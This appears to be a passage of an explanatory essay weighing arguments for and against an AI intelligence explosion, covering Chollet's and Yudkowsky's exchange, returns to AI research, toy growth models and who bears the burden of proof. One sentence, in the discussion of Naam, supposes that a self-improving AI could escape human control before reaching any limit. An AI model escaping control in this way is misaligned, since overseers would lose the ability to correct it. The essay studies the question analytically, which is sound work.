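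In August 2025, experts gave a median probability of 20 per cent that growth in effective compute would become three times as fast by 2029, and forecasters with strong track records gave 8 per cent. Anthropic's estimated doubling is still short of that and concerns a single company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's findings more dramatically and writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That extrapolation assumes AI will take over the remaining human work as quickly as it took over the rest, but METR's tests of judgement suggest that some of this work may be much harder to automate.

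There is also evidence that additional AI labour can quickly stop helping. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. People kept finding improvements, at an estimated cost of about 2,500 dollars for each 1 per cent gain. The study covered one kind of task, and newer models may make more progress before they stall.

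Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish the data that would make the near-term answer clearer:

- how fast their algorithms are improving, along with the computing power used to train models since 2024
- how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI
- how much AI contributes directly, such as its share of new technical advances

The ideal test of bottlenecks would give research teams random amounts of labour and computing power. Because that would be expensive, Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour instead of people, or asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

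The most useful measurement for the calibration would be the gain in research productivity from each new model, measured across several generations. One year of data since October 2025 cannot distinguish a single jump in pace from a pace that keeps rising. If the gain per unit stayed near 9 per cent over the next few models, a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future would look less likely. If it rose past 15 per cent while r stayed near 1, the loop would be strong enough to accelerate progress without more people or chips, at least until the returns changed.

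## Whether unrealistic assumptions make the disproofs irrelevant

Until researchers have measured that gain over several generations of AI, much of the case against an intelligence explosion will rest on models. Critics often dismiss the models as unrealistic, which can mean any of three things:

- One of the assumptions is false of real AI research.
- One of the assumptions already contains the conclusion.
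- The conclusion is true but answers a different question.

Each criticism is fair for at least one disproof. Naam assumed that every round has the same amount of computation, which isn't true of AI companies. Chollet's AI stagnates because he chose gains with a finite sum. Benthall's proof of linear growth concerns only the long run, while the worry is about what happens soon after AI passes human level.

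Gwern also accuses Naam of answering a different question. Naam argued that a self-improving AI would not reach "escape velocity", but neither Good nor Vernor Vinge, the novelist who popularised the idea of a singularity, assumed that intelligence must rise forever, since an AI could escape human control long before it reached any limit.

If an assumption is criticised as false, a sceptic can correct it and show that the result still holds. Circularity is harder to judge, because the conclusion of every valid proof follows from its premises. It is a valid objection only if the premise is as doubtful as the conclusion and nothing else supports the premise. Chollet offered his simulation as support for his assumption, but the simulation did not match it.

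### Fitting a model to the evolution of brains

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky argued that a model of how much intelligence a mind gains by working on its own improvement should be more than plausible. It should also fit what people already know about brain evolution and human technology. Some of the facts he listed seem to favour sceptics, such as chess ratings rising linearly as computing power grew exponentially. Others seem to favour an explosion, such as chips improving faster than spending on chip research grew. He warned against picking whichever fact looks most like AI, because all of them are true and a good model has to be consistent with them all.

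Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, so evolution did not need a hundredfold larger brain to get from Australopithecus, an early, small-brained relative of humans, to modern humans. Yudkowsky counts this against any model in which each step up in intelligence takes exponentially more hardware. The timing also seems to support his argument. About 3.2 million years separate Australopithecus from Homo erectus, and about 1.8 million separate Homo erectus from modern humans. If each advance had been ten times as hard as the one before, the second should have taken much longer.

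One objection is that evolution may have worked harder on intelligence later on, as brains came to matter more for survival. More selection in less time could then hide diminishing returns. Yudkowsky replies that the returns cannot have fallen very far. A new mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has a chance of only about 2s of spreading through the whole population. If it does spread in a population of N, it takes about

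2 ln(N)/s

generations. With 100,000 individuals, a 3 per cent advantage takes about 770 generations to spread, and a 0.1 per cent advantage takes about 23,000. If improvements to the brain had brought only tiny advantages, few would have spread in the time available.

This limits how far the fitness advantage fell, which is different from the gain in intelligence. Yudkowsky acknowledges that a slightly cleverer individual may sometimes have had a much better chance of finding a mate. His reading of the fossils is also hard to turn into a forecast. He thinks intelligence rose in proportion to accumulated selection, or somewhat faster. In Roth's model, proportional returns give exponential growth, while slightly better returns give a singularity. Nobody can measure the intelligence of extinct species well enough to tell which kind of returns they had.

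### When the minds behind a trend change

Yudkowsky also argued that trends produced by human minds may not hold once the minds change. He once asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil about a chart that showed computer progress continuing at the same pace even after a 1,000-dollar computer had become a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Yudkowsky reasoned that because human engineers had produced the trend, engineers who thought faster should produce a faster one. A mind running a million times as fast as ours would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and he found it hard to believe that such minds would still take 18 months to produce the next generation of chips.

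Economists call this kind of objection the Lucas critique. In 1976 Robert Lucas pointed out that a known trade-off between inflation and unemployment had shifted when the Federal Reserve tried to exploit it, because employers and workers changed their expectations. Yudkowsky illustrates the objection with Enrico Fermi's nuclear reactor of 1942. Each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, and the number doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow only because a few of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If the average had been 1.0006 counting only the neutrons that emerged at once, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi knew about this danger because he understood the mechanism, and he could not have learned of it from a graph of past readings.

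The economist Robin Hanson distrusts this kind of reasoning. He prefers to judge a new case by the record of similar ones, which psychologists call the outside view, and he warns against inventing new concepts for a distant future where nobody can test them. The outside view works well for familiar tasks such as Christmas shopping, where people predict when they will finish more accurately if they recall when they finished last year. Hanson compared a future transition with the arrival of humans, farming and industry, and expected the economy to double in between a week and a month.

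Yudkowsky answers that everyone picks different cases for comparison. Kurzweil chose the history of computer chips, while someone else chose prophecies of a new world, none of which had come true. Forecasts of AI research have the same problem, since comparing it to plant breeding suggests a slowdown, while comparing it to chip design suggests an explosion.

But looking for mechanisms does not favour an explosion as clearly as Yudkowsky suggests. He thinks that any regular rise in difficulty steep enough to prevent one would wrongly imply that human engineers could achieve only slower-than-exponential progress. That follows only if the number of engineers stays the same. If it doubles every five years, total research eventually does too, and under Roth's square root the technology then doubles every ten years, which is steady exponential progress. Yet if AI running on a fixed number of machines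 took over the research, the same square root would make growth linear.

A model without an explosion can therefore fit an exponential history. This particular model does not fit the history of chips, where the returns to research were much higher. For AI software, the estimates of r are consistent both with models that produce an explosion and with models that don't.

### Chollet's essay and Yudkowsky's reply

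In November 2017 Chollet published *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, a broader attack than his 2012 model. He argued that believers in an explosion misunderstand both intelligence and self-improving systems. Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered him passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). The reply gives the essay's title as "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", a much stronger claim.

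Chollet denied that any intelligence is general. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no method of solving problems beats chance on average across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replies that this average includes worlds without any patterns, and ours has many. He illustrates the point with two ways of predicting a biased coin. One always gives heads a probability of 73 per cent. The other, Laplace's rule, starts at 50 per cent and learns. After M heads and N tails, it gives heads a probability of

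(M + 1)/(M + N + 2)

For instance, Laplace's rule gives a 67 per cent chance of heads after 150 heads and 75 tails. Always predicting a 73 per cent chance is best if the coin lands heads 73 per cent of the time, but Laplace's rule is nearly as good after a couple of hundred tosses, and it also works for coins with any other bias. People are more general still, because they would notice a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails. An AI could be more general than people in the same way without solving every possible problem.

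Chollet also wrote that human intelligence is specialised in the problem of being human, and doubted that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days. Yudkowsky points out that people have walked on the Moon, which evolution did not prepare them for. He adds that needing some experience of a new environment does not mean needing much of it. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from DeepMind, taught itself in three days to play far better than any human. Chollet's examples of narrow AI are also out of date. In 2017 he cited systems that played Go or classified images, but AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them.

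Chollet also argued that people with exceptionally high IQs do not take over the world. Yudkowsky answers that none of them had a brain 100 times the normal size or 10,000 times as fast, so differences between people are a poor guide to what such a mind could do. He proposes checking whether an argument against superhuman intelligence would also have ruled out humans. The smartest chimpanzees do not build rockets, but it would have been wrong to infer from this that no human could reach the Moon. Chollet's claim that a brain with smarter parts has more trouble coordinating them also fails this test, since it would imply that humans cannot be much smarter than chimpanzees.

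This is a good test for arguments that no mind could be much better than existing ones. It is less useful against claims about speed, because humans took millions of years to surpass chimpanzees, and chimpanzees did not design humans.

Chollet's better argument is that no person could build an AI alone, because the work depends on knowledge and tools that billions of people have accumulated as a civilisation. He concludes that a superhuman AI could not build a better AI alone either. Yudkowsky replies that this assumes a limit on how far a single agent can get, and that such a limit does not hold in every field. AlphaGo Zero went beyond everything that generations of Go players had worked out together, and he asks why building AI should be different.

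Sceptics could answer that AI research differs from Go. AlphaGo Zero could practise against itself because Go has exact rules and every game has a clear winner. AI research needs experiments on scarce chips, and some of its results are hard to score.

Chollet thought human brains had never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky guesses that if researchers thought 1,000 times as fast but their computers were no faster, progress might become 50 times as fast. His guess implies an elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power of about 1.1, if faster thinking counts as more labour and the two inputs start with equal weight. That lies between Whitfill and Wu's two conflicting estimates, so neither Chollet's claim nor Yudkowsky's guess has firm support.

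The essay's last main argument was that self-improving systems are already common: empires use their armies to gain territory, investors reinvest their profits, and scientists build on earlier science. Chollet argued that bottlenecks keep such systems from growing exponentially and that science has progressed linearly. Yudkowsky objected that the world economy has grown exponentially, which refutes the general claim, although the economy also had a growing population. He broadly agreed that recent science has not sped up, but blamed human bureaucracies.

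The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017), in *On the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, thinks instead that science has been accelerating because each advance helps with others, as when physicists use computer simulations and engineers use quantum physics to build computers. None of the three proposes a unit of scientific progress, and without one, people could describe the same history as linear or accelerating.

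### What simple models are good for

Hanson defended simple models after reading a draft of Yudkowsky's paper. Yudkowsky had complained that Hanson's model of an economy run by copies of human minds left out faster, larger and better-designed minds. Hanson replied that modellers may reasonably neglect important factors and that "it is usually impossible not to do so". Yudkowsky accepted this but thought leaving out these factors would predictably make the estimate too low.

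If he is right about the direction of the error, Hanson's model is a poor forecast but still a usable lower limit. A disproof needs the opposite kind of error, one that overstates the AI's progress. If a sceptic assumed that an AI had unlimited chips and perfect cooperation between its copies, and still showed that its progress slowed down, those unrealistic assumptions would make the argument stronger.

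A toy model also shows which assumption a claim depends on. Because Roth had written his assumptions down, Christiano could find the one that mattered, which was that each discovery adds to intelligence instead of multiplying it. Yudkowsky expects most of the benefit of formal models to come from exposing assumptions. He suggested putting each side's position into equations, then compiling a common table of which assumptions lead to which outcomes and which historical facts count against those assumptions. He thought even a complete analysis would probably answer only a handful of yes-or-no questions.

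A result deserves more trust if it holds in models with different assumptions. For example, a minimum generation time rules out a singularity in Ord's model, where improvement happens in separate rounds. A fixed delay also rules one out in a continuous model where the speed of progress depends on how capable the AI was a set time earlier.

Agreement between models is much weaker evidence if they share the assumption that produces the result. Naam and Roth both concluded that diminishing returns prevent an explosion, but both assumed fixed hardware. The economists' models share a power law. Economists call exponential growth a knife edge because it requires an exponent of exactly 1, but Ord notes that this argument depends mostly on the assumed form of the equation.

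### When a false assumption does no harm

A false assumption is harmless if a more realistic one would lead to the same answer, so whether it matters depends on the question. The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, although developers improve AI in rounds. The table shows capability at t = 1 if it starts at 1 and k = 1.

| Growth exponent p | Continuous improvement | Ten rounds of improvement |
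|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.72 | 2.59 |
| 2 | infinite | 6.1 |

The false assumption causes an error of about 5 per cent for exponential growth. For p = 2, the continuous equation gives a singularity where the AI that improves in rounds has only a sixfold gain. But the equation can still be used only to judge whether a ten-thousandfold gain is close, because with p = 2 the AI that improves in rounds passes that level by t = 1.5.

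Among the disproofs, fixed hardware is essential to Naam's ceiling but harmless in Chollet's 2012 model.

### The same standard for models that explode

The model in which an AI replaces its human engineer assumes that improvements never get harder to find, but they did get harder to find in the fields that Bloom and colleagues studied. The model still produces a singularity if improvements get moderately harder to find, but not if they get much harder.

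Thorstad accuses Bostrom of circularity. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper, many of Bostrom's examples plausibly describe AI improving rapidly but give no evidence that it will, while others restate the hypothesis, such as the suggestion that one software insight might be all that is still needed for an intelligence explosion.

Some explosive models also answer a different question, such as those that predict an unlimited supply of AI researchers but not more capable ones.

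Another weakness in the case for an explosion is the argument that a mind much smarter than ours might find ways to improve itself that nobody has thought of. No sceptic could refute this, whatever the facts were. Yudkowsky concedes that this is a flaw in the argument, and he intends his own case to stand without it.

### Too much detail for the evidence

A model can also be too elaborate. Forethought calls Davidson and Houlden's model of a software explosion "extremely basic". One reader agreed that the equations were simple but complained that the analysis around them was far too detailed for the evidence. The reader thought that dozens of pages of estimates and a computer simulation would lead people to overestimate how much anyone knew. The reader also objected to Davidson's claim to be modelling "exactly how big" an explosion might be, because they saw no evidence in the paper about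 the limits of software, which determine the size. Another commenter compared such work to calculating a square's area to ten digits when the length of its side might be off by 10 per cent.

Davidson answered that he had only rough ranges for a few parameters, and that he used the simulation to work out what those ranges implied. An explicit model also let other people try their own numbers. He removed the word "exactly", added warnings about guesswork, and argued that the paper contained at least as much evidence as earlier work, including Yudkowsky's.

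Davidson disputed the claim that the paper had no evidence about the size of an explosion. For instance, ten years' worth of progress would require efficiency to rise about ten-billion-fold. He considered this large by historical standards and thought r might well fall below 1 along the way. However, he conceded that his range for the limits, based largely on guesses by people with relevant expertise, was much too narrow. A wider range would raise the probability of very large explosions.

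That concession weakens the results, because a simulation that combines uncertain ranges correctly is still unreliable if the ranges are wrong. Davidson and Houlden assume that software will reach its limits after 6 to 16 years' worth of progress. Their simulation therefore cannot produce an explosion worth 30 years of progress, so their percentages are not evidence against one.

### Who has to prove what

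Felten and Thorstad put the burden of proof on people who expect an intelligence explosion, Thorstad because he considers the hypothesis extraordinary. Yudkowsky puts it on anyone who expects minds to become much harder to improve just above the human level. He sees no reason for the difficulty to jump there, because people do science with brains that evolved for other purposes, and most cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. But steadily rising difficulty, without a jump, could be enough for Thorstad's argument.

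Part of this disagreement is about how likely an explosion seemed before anyone looked at the evidence. Suppose researchers find evidence that is five times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it is not. Someone who started at 1 per cent should move to about 5 per cent, and someone who started at 30 per cent to about 68 per cent. They can agree about the new evidence and still reach opposite conclusions. Assigning the burden of proof to one of them does not show which starting point was reasonable.

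Who bears the burden of proof is clearer when an argument relies on a special definition. If self-improvement means a rise in the algorithmic complexity of an isolated program, Mahoney's theorem shows that it must be extremely slow. Yudkowsky accepts the proof, but says that anyone who infers that an explosion is impossible must also show that an AI needs such a rise to have a large effect on the world, a claim he considers blatantly false. He makes a similar objection to the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord, who counted a machine as improving itself only if it became able to compute things that no ordinary computer can. An AI could surpass people at every kind of research without gaining that ability.

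Refuting a disproof does not establish the opposite conclusion. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky wrote that he was not trying to make the whole case for an explosion, and that an invalid argument is bad even if its conclusion is true. Even if all of his objections to Chollet's essay are correct, r for AI software could still be above or below 1.
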